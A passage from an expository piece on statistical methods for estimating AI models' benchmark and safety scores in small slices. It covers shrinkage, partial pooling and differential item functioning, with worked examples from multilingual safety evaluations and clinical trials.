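A language effect in *DEPART* is an average over models and benchmarks, but an evaluator usually wants one model's score on one test. In the fuller regression, pairings of model and language still departed from the prediction by 4.4 points on understanding and 5.3 on reasoning, and pairings of benchmark and language added 3.1 and 3.6 points. Combining these with the small remaining language effect gives a σ of about 5.6 points for understanding and 6.7 for reasoning.

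For a slice of 100 items with a true score near 60%, these larger values give shrinkage weights of 0.57 and 0.65. An evaluator who used only the 3.5 and 2.1 points in the table would get 0.34 and 0.16, and would trust the features far too much. Uppadhyay and colleagues think the unexplained pairings almost certainly come from undisclosed choices of training data, though they didn't test this.

A feature's effect can also vary between models. Tokenizer fertility, the average number of pieces a model's software splits a word into, had no clear effect on reasoning scores across the seven models together, but its effect in individual models varied by about 6 points around the average. The effect of language on safety scores may vary even more, since Zhang and colleagues found that some model families were less safe outside English and others safer. The language gap may also be smaller in stronger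 models, since by Anthropic's figures Claude Opus 5.5 does almost as well in other languages as in English.

Policy areas have no obvious counterpart to script or language family. An evaluator could rate each area by how technical it is, but with 16 areas, every added feature leaves less data for estimating σ². Taking a feature's effect from earlier evaluations avoids that problem but assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

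Deciding which features to condition on also takes judgement. Lindley and Novick reuse the patients' numbers for two varieties of a plant, with high yield in place of recovery and height in place of sex. The white variety yields better overall but worse among both tall and short plants, and they would still plant it. The two cases differ because a plant's variety can affect its height, while a treatment can't affect a patient's sex.

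*DEPART* (Uppadhyay et al.) argues that if a model's score in a low-resource language rises only because of features such as its similarity to English, the gain probably isn't a real improvement in multilingual ability. But similarity to English is a property of the trained model, so it is more like the plant's height than the patient's sex. If more Swahili training text raises that similarity and the model then answers more Swahili questions correctly, the model has improved at Swahili. It makes sense to condition on similarity when predicting a thin slice's score, but not when judging whether the training worked.

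### When benchmarks are the slices

Uppadhyay and colleagues also divided the variance of all the scores, which shows how well a model's result on one benchmark predicts its result on another. On understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance, and the interaction between model and benchmark for 13.6%. On reasoning, differences between models accounted for only 12.7%, and the interaction for 46.3%.

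If we ignore the other components, the correlation between models' levels on two benchmarks is the model share divided by the sum of the two shares. This correlation is 0.83 for understanding and 0.22 for reasoning. A strong result on one knowledge test is therefore good evidence about another, but a strong result in mathematics is poor evidence about commonsense reasoning.

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that the reasoning benchmarks test different capabilities and that evaluators should report them separately. They may be right, but the benchmarks also differed in format. The mathematics benchmarks required models to write out an answer, while the commonsense ones scored how likely the model found each of several options. A model that is bad at producing answers in the expected form would do badly only on the mathematics benchmarks, and with seven models, one or two such models could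 account for much of the interaction.

### Nested groupings

Evaluators who know which slices are related can group them. They can then model each slice's true score as a group mean plus a deviation, and each group mean as an overall mean plus a deviation. This requires exchangeability only among slices in the same group and among the groups themselves. When a slice has little data, its estimate is informed mainly by the other slices in its group. Slices in other groups affect the estimate only to the extent that the group's own slices leave its mean uncertain.

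*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* treats domains as independent, so results in Python inform the estimate for C++ but not the one for law. It leaves the choice of groups to the assessor. It then combines the estimates, weighting each type of task by how often users bring it, so a Python developer can look at one subdomain while the vendor looks at the whole system.

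An invented example shows when it matters whether scores are pooled. A language with 25 items scores 50%, the other languages in its family average 60%, and the mean of all languages is 80%. True scores vary by 3 points within a family, and family means vary by 8 points. The table gives the estimate for the 25-item language under three assumptions.

| Data on the relatives | All languages exchangeable | Families exchangeable | Families independent |
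|---|---|---|---|
| Three relatives, 400 items each | 67% | 60% | 59% |
| One relative, 25 items | 67% | 65% | 55% |

When a slice has three well-tested relatives, the family mean is already clear, so sharing information across families hardly matters. It matters much more when the slice has only one thinly tested relative, because the other families are then the main source of information about the family mean. Treating domains as independent therefore does little harm unless a whole domain has little data. The correlations implied by *DEPART* suggest that assuming independence would discard useful evidence among knowledge tests but much less among reasoning tests.

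The groups themselves may be hard to define. Hindi and Urdu are closely related as spoken languages but use different scripts, so a tree based on language family would group them together, while one based on script would separate them. Unlike a single tree, a regression can use both features at once.

The results can also determine which slices are close. Zheng and Wason do this for a planned trial of one drug in early-stage and late-stage patients with a liver disease and in patients with Parkinson's disease. Their method estimates each group separately, measures how much the resulting distributions overlap, and borrows the most information from the groups with the greatest overlap. They also describe an earlier approach that gives each group some probability of not being exchangeable with the others.

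Zheng and Wason measure overlap with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. For two bell curves 10 points apart, the distance is 0.98 if each has a standard error of 2 points, but only 0.34 if each has a standard error of 10. Two slices with little data can therefore look similar merely because the evaluator knows little about either, and the method would then borrow heavily between them.

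## What shrinkage gains on average and hides in one slice

Partial pooling pulls each slice's estimate towards a common value, which statisticians call shrinkage. This lowers the average error across slices, but the average can hide that a slice whose true score lies far from the others may get a worse estimate than its own items would have given. Statisticians have studied both effects since the 1950s.

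### The James–Stein result

Suppose an evaluator has k slices with true scores μ₁, …, μₖ. The direct estimates y₁, …, yₖ have independent bell-curve errors, all with sampling variance d. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published this estimator:

estimate of μᵢ = (1 − (k − 2)d/S) × yᵢ, where S = y₁² + … + yₖ²

It moves every direct estimate towards zero by the same fraction. To use another target, such as 90%, an evaluator can measure all scores as differences from that target. For three or more slices, the expected squared error summed over the slices is lower than that of the direct estimates, whatever the true scores are. With one or two slices, no estimator has a lower summed error than the direct estimates for all possible true scores.

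The estimator works because direct estimates are too spread out. Each yᵢ² has an expected value of μᵢ² + d, so noise adds kd to the expected value of S. Moving every estimate a fraction c of the way to zero removes some of this excess spread. If c is fixed in advance, the total expected squared error is

(1 − c)²kd + c²M, where M = μ₁² + … + μₖ²

This is smallest when c = kd/(kd + M). The evaluator doesn't know M, but S is an unbiased estimate of kd + M. With one slice, S is too noisy to set c safely. S becomes more accurate as the number of slices grows, and with three or more, using k − 2 instead of k guarantees a gain.

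The gain depends on how close the target is to the true scores. If all eight true scores equal the target, the total error falls from 8d to 2d. If they are far from it, then S is large, so the estimates barely move and the gain is close to zero. An evaluator who uses the slices' own mean as the target has to replace k − 2 with k − 3, and so needs at least four slices.

The guarantee covers only the total. To see what happens to a single slice, suppose its true score lies a distance Δ from the common mean in the partial pooling formula. Its expected squared error after shrinkage is w²d + (1 − w)²Δ², while the direct estimate has an error of d. With w = σ²/(σ² + d), shrinkage helps this slice only if

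Δ² < 2σ² + d

If σ is 4 points and the slice's standard error is 11 points, the limit is about 12 points. Shrinkage makes scores more accurate for slices closer to the mean than that, and less accurate for slices further away. When true scores follow a bell curve with spread σ, at most about 16% of slices lie beyond the limit, so most gain. But people who speak a language whose score becomes less accurate don't benefit from a more accurate score in French.

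### Limiting how far an estimate may move

In the early 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a remedy they called limited translation. The evaluator computes the shrunken estimate as usual but doesn't let it move more than a chosen number of standard errors, D, from the direct estimate. With D = 1, a score with a standard error of 11 points can move by at most 11 points.

The cap limits the damage to an unusual slice. If w is fixed, the expected squared error without a cap grows without limit as Δ² increases. With the cap, it is at most (1 + D²)d, which for D = 1 is twice the expected squared error of the direct estimate.

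If true scores follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread, a cap of one standard error loses about 6% of the reduction in squared error when w is 0.5, and never more than 15%. Shrinkage would move most slices' estimates by less than one standard error anyway, so the cap mainly affects the few whose direct estimates are far from the common mean.

### The estimators of 2024

Several studies in 2024 applied these methods to the evaluation of AI systems. Herlihy and colleagues used 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the ground truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. From each sample they estimated six measures of how well a model predicted readmission, such as accuracy and false negative rate, in 32 groups defined by race, age and sex. They compared direct estimates with a version of James–Stein, empirical Bayes and their own structured regression. Empirical Bayes is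 partial pooling with the common mean and σ² estimated from the data. Structured regression predicts each group's score from its attributes and shrinks the coefficients.

All three shrinkage methods were much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. They performed about equally well, although structured regression tended to do best in the small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should.

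Herlihy and colleagues also applied structured regression to five commercial speech recognition systems. The direct estimates showed the highest error rates for Black men and the lowest for white women, and the regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the mean. It moved them further when the analysis counted each of the 105 speakers once instead of treating all 4,282 recordings as independent. Because the true error rates are unknown, nobody can tell whether this made the estimates better or only made the racial gap look smaller.

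Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes on four small language models taking multiple-choice tests, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. They predicted accuracy on each topic with a regression, then averaged the prediction with the direct estimate, using the same kind of weight as in partial pooling. The mean squared error was on average 30% lower than for direct estimates and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and on most tests they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%.

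The exception was the set of tasks requiring an exact text answer in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. There, the direct estimates had a mean squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 for empirical Bayes and 0.0195 for the regression. Most BIG-bench subgroups are large, so their direct estimates were already good, and mixing in the regression's poor predictions made them less accurate. In principle the weight should prevent this, but the evaluator has to estimate the weight too, and that estimate can be wrong.

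Khodak and colleagues found a weakness in the James–Stein approach. The usual version for groups of unequal size moves every group's score the same fraction of the way towards the overall mean, however many items the group has. In the eight-language example, the version that Herlihy and colleagues used would move every score 26% of the way, which would put the eighth language at 68%. That is a mild correction for a score based on 20 prompts, but the same fraction would apply to a score based on 200. Khodak and colleagues also found that this estimator often did worse than complete pooling when data were very scarce.

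Khodak and colleagues' method, SureMap, shrinks estimates for small groups more than for large ones and estimates from the data how much each attribute matters. It can also use results from other organizations that have evaluated the same model. In a test on US census data, they treated 50 states and territories as separate clients, each evaluating one income-prediction model on its own population. With 10% of the data, SureMap typically halved the average error of the direct estimates and improved the results for all but two clients.

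In a similar test on speech recognition, the James–Stein method that borrowed across clients did much worse for clients whose results were far from the rest, but SureMap didn't have this problem. That is encouraging, though the test compared whole clients rather than single groups within a client. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards "less disparity" between groups and can make a system look fairer than it is.

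SureMap also chooses its settings by minimizing a squared error that weights each group by its number of items, so an error in a language with 20 prompts counts a tenth as much as the same error in a language with 200. This makes sense if the aim is to use the data efficiently, but a developer who worries most about languages with few prompts would want more equal weights.

### The phi-4 benchmark study

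The small gain from pooling alone is the most useful result in the September 2026 study by Kawano and colleagues. They tested Microsoft's phi-4 on the 34 task types. They had its results on all 9,324 questions, so they knew its true accuracy on each type. They then drew 100 random samples, each with 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type, and compared the estimates from several methods with the true accuracies.

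The most useful outside information Kawano and colleagues had was each question's historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. Those models did not include phi-4 or any model fine-tuned from it. The table shows how the root mean squared error over the 34 task types fell as the researchers added one component at a time.

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
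| Direct estimates | 0.082 |
| Adding partial pooling towards a common mean | 0.080 |
| Adding a correction for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 0.072 |
| Adding a prediction from each task type's average difficulty | 0.061 |
| Adding pooling among task types in the same benchmark | 0.059 |

The correction in the third row works within a task type. If the 27 sampled questions are easier than the rest, the estimator lowers the score to compensate. The prediction in the fourth row replaces the common mean, so the estimate for a task type on which earlier models did poorly shrinks towards a low score instead of an average one. These two uses of historical difficulty produced almost nine-tenths of the total gain.

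Pooling alone probably did so little because the task types differ greatly, from following instructions to solving mathematics problems. Their common mean is a poor guide to phi-4's accuracy on any one of them. If true accuracies had a spread of 25 points and each direct estimate had a standard error of 8.2 points, w would be 0.90, and even ideal pooling towards a known mean would lower the typical error only to 7.8 points.

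The gains also depended on the quality of the outside information. Kawano and colleagues repeated the study using the answers of a single earlier model instead of historical difficulty. The best estimator's error was 0.070 with a small general model and 0.072 with a model specialized in mathematics. The two models' answers predicted about equally well whether phi-4 would answer a given question correctly. The general model's answers better predicted which task types would be hard for phi-4, because the specialist did well on mathematics but poorly at following instructions.

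Bad information can make estimates worse. One common method, which corrects each direct estimate with the predictions at full strength, raised the error from 0.082 to about 0.105 when either single model was the predictor. A version that first estimated how much of the correction to apply stayed close to the direct estimates.

Smoothing, the study's term for this kind of shrinkage, helped less with more data, as the formula implies. The best estimator's error was 27% below that of the direct estimates when the sample contained 10% of the questions, and 18% below when it contained 30%.

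The same study divided users' ratings of 68,371 chatbot responses into 63 combinations of model and type of conversation. With about 108 ratings per combination, the best smoother lowered the error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a scale of 1 to 100. This smoother used a language model's predicted rating for each response and features of the response, such as its length and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives. In the quarter of combinations with the least precise direct estimates, the 95% intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7. Those combinations also had the lowest satisfaction, so the smoother had the most influence where an overly favourable estimate would do the most harm.

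These results are strong evidence that smoothing with good outside information improves the average. They are weaker evidence about unusual slices, because the benchmark errors are averaged over all 34 task types and the chatbot errors are weighted by traffic. Kawano and colleagues also excluded a task type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly. In each sample, they left out any type whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, an average of 0.6 types per sample. These exclusions removed some of the most extreme slices, where the formula works worst.

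Shrinking towards a prediction based on historical difficulty can also hide a new weakness. If earlier models did well on some type of task and the new model does badly, the prediction will be too high, and shrinking towards it would make the weakness look smaller. Finding new weaknesses is one of the main reasons to test a new model.

### What happens to the eighth language

In the eight-language example, the eighth language has 12 safe responses out of 20, while the others score 90%. Suppose the developer holds the common mean at 90% and, based on earlier evaluations, assumes that true rates vary by σ = 4 points. The sampling variance of the eighth score is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012, so

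w = 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.012) = 0.12

estimate = 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 90% = 86.5%

The variance of the remaining uncertainty is w × d, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of 79% to 94%. Shrinkage has reduced the observed gap of 30 points to a reported gap of 3.5 points. Unlike the direct interval, the new one includes 90%, so a reader would see no clear sign that the eighth language is less safe.

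The arithmetic is correct if the assumptions are. With σ at 4 points, a true rate of 60% would lie 7.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. The same gap is only 2.7 times the standard error of the direct estimate, so the formula treats nearly all of it as sampling error. But if the true rate is 60%, the shrunken estimate has a typical error of 26.5 points, compared with 11 for the direct estimate.

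The result depends heavily on σ and on the number of prompts:

| Assumed σ | Prompts in the eighth language, 60% safe | w | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 20 | 0.12 | 86.5% | 79% to 94% |
| 10 points | 20 | 0.45 | 76% | 62% to 91% |
| 4 points | 200 | 0.57 | 73% | 68% to 78% |

The last row is the most worrying, because 200 prompts are enough to show that the eighth language is different. The direct interval would be 53% to 67%, which doesn't overlap with the shrunken one. Collecting ten times as many prompts has narrowed the shrunken interval, but it is centered on a value that the data contradict because the assumed σ is wrong.

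A cap of one standard error would hold the estimate at 71% with 20 prompts and at 63% with 200, so the gap would remain visible in both cases.

A developer could also re-estimate σ from all eight slices. If the eighth language counts as much as the others, its low score raises the estimated spread, which weakens the shrinkage. The formula that Fogliato and colleagues used weights every slice equally. With the common mean still at 90%, it gives a σ of 9.7 points and an estimate of 77% for the eighth language. The formula in Herlihy and colleagues gives more weight to slices with more items. Its σ is only 3.0 points, which would shrink the gap even further, to about 2 points, if nothing else in the calculation changed. Seven identical scores and one outlier on 20 prompts are too little data to estimate σ well.

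A binomial model works directly with the count of safe responses. If true rates follow a beta distribution (a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same mean and spread, this model gives an estimate of 82%, with an interval of about 73% to 90%. The bell-curve formula shrinks the score more because it computes d from the observed 60%. Responses vary more at a rate of 60% than at 90%, so the low score makes the 20 prompts look less informative.

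Whichever model the developer uses, a raw count of 12 safe responses out of 20 is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind the shrinkage before accepting the estimate, and to check the prompts and their grading. If the true rate were 90%, the probability of 12 or fewer safe responses would be about 0.0004. A developer who tested 100 languages with 20 prompts each, all with a true rate of 90%, would have only a 4% chance of seeing even one result that low. Letting true rates vary by 4 points, as in the beta model, raises the probability for a single language to about 0.003.

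### Typical and atypical subgroups in clinical trials

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well in every group of patients. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation that, unlike the AI evaluation studies above, scores typical and atypical subgroups separately.

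Wolbers and colleagues simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 247 events (deaths or relapses). Ten characteristics divided the patients into 25 overlapping subgroups, each containing 15% to 80% of them. They measured benefit by the hazard ratio, the rate of events with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. They simulated six scenarios 1,000 times each, from a drug that worked equally well for everyone to one whose effect varied widely.

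This gave 150 combinations of subgroup and scenario. Wolbers and colleagues counted 29 as atypical because the true hazard ratio was at least about 10% above or below the overall one. They compared separate estimates and complete pooling with several ways of shrinking the differences between subgroups. Ridge penalizes the squares of the differences, and the lasso penalizes their absolute sizes. The horseshoe, a Bayesian method, assumes that most differences are close to zero but a few may be large. Model averaging combines models that each allow a single subgroup to differ.

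The table gives the average root mean squared error on the log hazard ratio scale and the highest error in any atypical subgroup. The last column comes from a scenario in which the drug worked in every subgroup but one, and shows how often that subgroup had the weakest estimated effect.

| Method | Typical subgroups | Atypical subgroups | Worst atypical subgroup | Subgroup without benefit found |
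|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 51% |
| Complete pooling | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.68 | never |
| Ridge | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 20% |
| Lasso | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 52% |
| Horseshoe | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Model averaging | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 66% |

Almost all the gain went to typical subgroups. The horseshoe lowered their average error from 0.22 to 0.14, or from roughly 25% of the hazard ratio to 15%. In atypical subgroups it lowered the error only from 0.24 to 0.23, and in the worst of them the error was higher than with separate estimates. Because about four-fifths of the subgroups were typical, the average error across all of them still looks excellent, at 0.16 compared with 0.23 for separate estimates.

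The horseshoe's intervals had the same weakness. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time in typical subgroups, 89% in atypical ones, and 78% in the worst subgroup. Coverage for the separate estimates' intervals stayed close to 95% throughout. An evaluator who checks only average coverage could miss that the intervals are too narrow, or in the wrong place, for the slices that matter most.

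The last column of the table shows that shrinkage can either help or hurt in finding the subgroup without benefit. Separate estimates identified it only about half the time, because noise often made another subgroup look worse. The horseshoe identified it 65% of the time, probably because it removed much of that noise while leaving large differences fairly intact. Ridge identified it only 20% of the time, although its average errors were almost the same as the horseshoe's. The partial pooling formula resembles ridge, since ridge's squared penalty corresponds to assuming that true differences follow a bell curve.

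So the assumed shape of the differences matters as well as the amount of shrinkage. If most languages are alike and a few are very different, a method that allows for occasional large gaps seems better than one that assumes a bell curve. But the simulation can't show how large the benefit would be for AI evaluations. Even its smallest subgroup had about 150 patients, and most of the atypical subgroups differed far less from the rest than the eighth language does.

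Wolbers and colleagues also applied the horseshoe to a real trial of 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The new treatment had an overall hazard ratio of 0.66. In low-risk patients the direct estimate was 1.17, with an interval of 0.63 to 2.19, so the treatment appeared slightly harmful. The horseshoe estimate was 0.74, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.54, which indicated a likely benefit instead. The shrunken estimate may well be closer to the truth, because the subgroup had only 40 events and there was no medical reason to expect low-risk patients to respond differently. Wolbers and colleagues recommend publishing such estimates alongside the direct ones, which would let a doctor see both the apparent harm and how little evidence there was for it.

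## Language slices and the question of what a lower score means

Suppose the developer in the eight-language example writes 2,000 more prompts in the eighth language and the score stays at 60%. Sampling error is now negligible, so the developer no longer needs the other languages to estimate the score. But the developer still doesn't know why it is 30 points below the others. The model may be less careful in that language, in which case retraining would help, or the translated prompts may be harder to handle safely, in which case retranslating them would help. The cause also matters for pooling, because results in other languages may be good evidence of which prompts are hard but poor evidence of how the model behaves in this one.

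### What one model's scores can reveal

In the response formula, γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every item, and δ is the model's own departure from its overall ability in that language. If every α is 1 and every τ is zero, the logit of success on item i is

θ + δ − β_i − γ

So we can estimate only the difference δ − γ from the scores. In the example it is −1.79, the change in logits from 90% to 60%. That fits γ = 1.79 and δ = 0, meaning the prompts are harder for every model. It also fits γ = 0 and δ = −1.79, a deficit in this model alone, or even γ = 3 and δ = 1.21, a model that does unusually well in a very hard language. All of these give the same probability for every response. More prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help us divide it between γ and δ.

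To divide it, the developer needs other models. Suppose three of them answer the same prompts, which for simplicity are all equally difficult:

| Model | Other seven languages | Eighth language | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the developer's) | 90% | 60% | 1.79 |
| B | 95% | 80% | 1.56 |
| C | 85% | 55% | 1.53 |
| D | 90% | 88% | 0.20 |

All four models face the same γ, so it cancels when we subtract one model's drop from another's. Model A lost 0.23 logits more than B and 1.59 more than D. But our estimate of A's own deficit depends on which models we use as the reference. If we assume that B and C have no deficit on average, γ is 1.55 and A's deficit is 0.25. If we assume this of D alone, A's deficit is 1.59, and if we assume it of B, C and D together, it is 0.69. Anyone who reports a model's deficit in a language should therefore name the reference models.

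The same ambiguity remains with many models, because adding a constant to γ and to every model's δ in that language leaves the predictions unchanged. The values of δ that Zhang and colleagues estimated for languages other than English average −0.26, but the values would fit the responses equally well if 0.26 were added to every δ and every γ. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on the priors, and the negative average doesn't show that models are usually less safe outside English.

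### A weakness that every model shares

One objection is that this method hides any weakness all models share. Suppose every available model has seen little Swahili text and is 1.8 logits less safe in Swahili. The comparison then attributes the whole drop to γ, and no model appears to have a deficit, even though Swahili speakers still get the unsafe answers.

The objection is correct, and better statistics can't resolve it, because the scores would look the same whether all the models were weak or all the prompts were hard.

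The situation is also likely to arise, because companies train their models on much of the same web text. The 61 configurations in the study by Zhang and colleagues are 16 models from five families, each run at up to four sampling settings. The settings made little difference, since two settings of one model differed in ability by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar overall safety rates. A weakness shared by five companies' models is much more plausible than one shared by 61 independent test-takers.

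How much this matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model in Swahili needs the net value, because users receive the unsafe answers whatever their cause. Nobody should subtract γ from a published safety rate. The difference in δ is useful for choosing between two models, or for checking whether a competitor has solved a problem that the developer's own model still has.

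Evidence from outside the scores can help divide the shared part. One approach is to change the translation and keep the same models. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a language model. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the models averaged 91.2% in English, 81.2% in the human translation and 87.1% in the new one. The gap to English therefore fell from 10.0 points to 4.1. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, it fell from 4.7 points to 1.1.

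The smaller gap may understate the true one. The paper suggests that machine translations stay close to the English source, which makes them easier for these models than text that a person wrote or translated. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) likewise warns that models may recognize English cues that survive translation. Still, the comparison shows that much of the larger gap comes from the test rather than the language.

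Another approach is to control task complexity, as *XLGoBench* (2026) does with algorithmic puzzles in English and six other languages. Models scored near 100% in every language on the simplest versions, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity. A faulty translation should have caused failures on the simple versions too. A uniform shift would produce this pattern, because a shift of one logit lowers success from 99.3% to 98.2% on items five logits below a model's ability, but from 50% to 27% on items that match its ability. The gaps therefore seem to reflect a real weakness, even where the models share it and the formula would count it in γ. Safety tests have no obvious equivalent of this check, because nobody can generate harmful requests at graded levels of complexity from one template.

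The size of γ also depends on the test's content. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most of the errors it examined on two multilingual benchmarks involved faulty logic or wrong facts, and few involved misunderstood questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which some models' scores for locally sourced and translated questions differ by more than 20 points. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply γ from a translated mathematics test to a test of local knowledge in the same language.

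### How a DIF test works

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) estimate τ to find single items that have shifted. In human testing, researchers compare people of equal ability in two groups and check whether an item is harder for one group. With language models, the same test-takers answer both versions, but *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, explains that the language itself affects how well a model performs, so matching on ability has no clear meaning.

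Dhar and colleagues used anchor items instead. For the mathematics test, the procedure was as follows:

1. They fitted the Rasch model to each language separately, which gave every item a difficulty on that language's own scale.
2. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks varied least, 63 of the 250 items.
3. They used the anchors to put each language on the same scale as English.
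4. For each of the other 187 items, they calculated how far its difficulty still differed from its English difficulty.
5. They compared that shift with its standard error, using a correction that limits false alarms to about 5% of the flagged items.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.4 logits in English and 2.1 in Swahili, and the anchor items average 1.2 logits higher in Swahili. The item's own shift is 2.1 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.5 logits. With a standard error of 0.3, this shift is too small to count as DIF.

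The procedure is circular, because choosing anchors requires knowing which items haven't shifted, which is what the test is meant to find out. Ranking items by stability doesn't solve this. If a translator makes every request sound more formal, and this lowers every item's difficulty equally, the ranks stay the same and the anchors shift with the rest. The whole effect then appears as part of the general difference between the languages. A DIF test can find items that depart from the majority, but it can't reveal a fault that all items share, whichever anchors are chosen.

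Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when a standard method that builds up the anchor set over repeated rounds found no prompts that were stable in all ten languages. They therefore excluded prompts that models almost always or almost never handled safely. For the rest, they calculated a statistic that measures how much a prompt's difficulty and discrimination differ between English and another language. They used the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors.

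They then tested this method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. The table shows what percentage of the 40 chosen anchors had shifted.

| Prompts that shifted | Anchors chosen at random | Equal numbers harder and easier | Mix estimated from the real data | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 17% | 34% |
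| 50% | 50% | 4% | 27% | 60% |

The method works very well when shifts in both directions balance. When half the prompts shift the same way, it does worse than choosing at random, because the shifted prompts start to look like the normal ones. The column based on real data is moderately reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues used their own anchors to help estimate that mix, and they describe the result as a consistency check. The anchors are more stable than the remaining prompts but far from perfectly stable. In a separate test that doesn't rely on the response formula, they showed a type of DIF in three of the nine other languages on average, compared with 5.6 for the remaining prompts.

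### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues gave 315 prompts in each of ten languages to the 61 configurations and collected ten responses to each prompt, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time on whether a response was safe. Chance-corrected agreement was lower in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese (0.73 to 0.74) than in English (0.96), although each language's figure comes from only 30 responses.

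English had the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, English had the highest rate in six of 16 models. The gap was widest in Grok models that don't reason before answering, which gave unsafe responses 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For Grok models that do reason, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so a few prompts could decide which language had the highest rate.

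Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a dataset that shares four of the ten languages, and again found English least safe in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But those 22 included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than before. The reversal therefore appears in more than one dataset, but which model families show it depends partly on the dataset, which is a reason not to apply a family's δ from one test to another.

 

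Incomprehension doesn't explain the reversal in Grok, though its rate was higher in Javanese, at about 4%, than in English, at 0.6%.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because all models received the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why some families reverse and others don't. This argument again relies on γ cancelling, which happens only if awkward wording affects every model equally. But one model might refuse an oddly phrased request that another answers.

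Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, tested models on 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean and found less harmful output in Korean. When they removed the jailbreak tactics and made the requests directly, closed-source models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-source models were less safe in Korean than in English. They conclude that part of the apparent safety in Korean reflects how specialized the prompts were. A low rate of unsafe responses in a translated test may likewise mean that the attack translated badly.

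### Which prompts shift, and why

Zhang and colleagues also counted the prompts that were harder in another language than in English after allowing for the language's general offset. They made up 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. A prompt counted if its τ exceeded the size of γ, so the shares depend on how the fit divided each language's general shift between γ and δ.

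The average size of τ, which includes shifts in both directions, doesn't depend on that division. Javanese is still highest by this measure, at 0.89, but Swahili, at 0.60, is below Korean (0.78) and close to most of the others. The evidence for unusually many prompt-specific shifts is therefore stronger for Javanese than for Swahili.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. That seems surprisingly little, given that native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. One reason may be that the automatic quality scores are poor, since their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and only 0.09 in Chinese. But the native speakers' ratings were also almost uncorrelated with τ.

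Bad translations matter more among the extreme cases. Six of the prompts with the most extreme τ were severely mistranslated, compared with about two expected by chance. Native speakers also reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and judged that 12 involved a concept or framing that didn't carry over to the other culture. Fixing the worst translations will therefore remove some of the largest outliers but leave most of the variation in τ.

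Some of that variation may come from the English versions. In the strongest common pattern, a prompt's τ values rose or fell together in all nine other languages, and one prompt accounted for seven of the 15 highest values. A prompt that looks unusually hard in nine translations may instead be unusually easy in English, for example because safety training covered that English phrase. This would help explain why the list of flagged prompts changed so much when Zhang and colleagues changed the reference language.

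Wording can also change a score within a single language. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares stereotype scores in English with those in seven other languages, using reworded English items as a baseline. It counts only the part of a language gap that exceeds the effect of rewording as a language effect. The same control would make τ easier to interpret, since a single English wording is an unreliable standard for nine translations.

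### Predicting a language that nobody has tested

The most direct evidence about what languages can share comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the formula to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response received a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

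| Data left out of the fitting | Formula without τ | Formula with τ | Best simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.887 | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| One whole model family | 0.807 | 0.834 | 0.863 |

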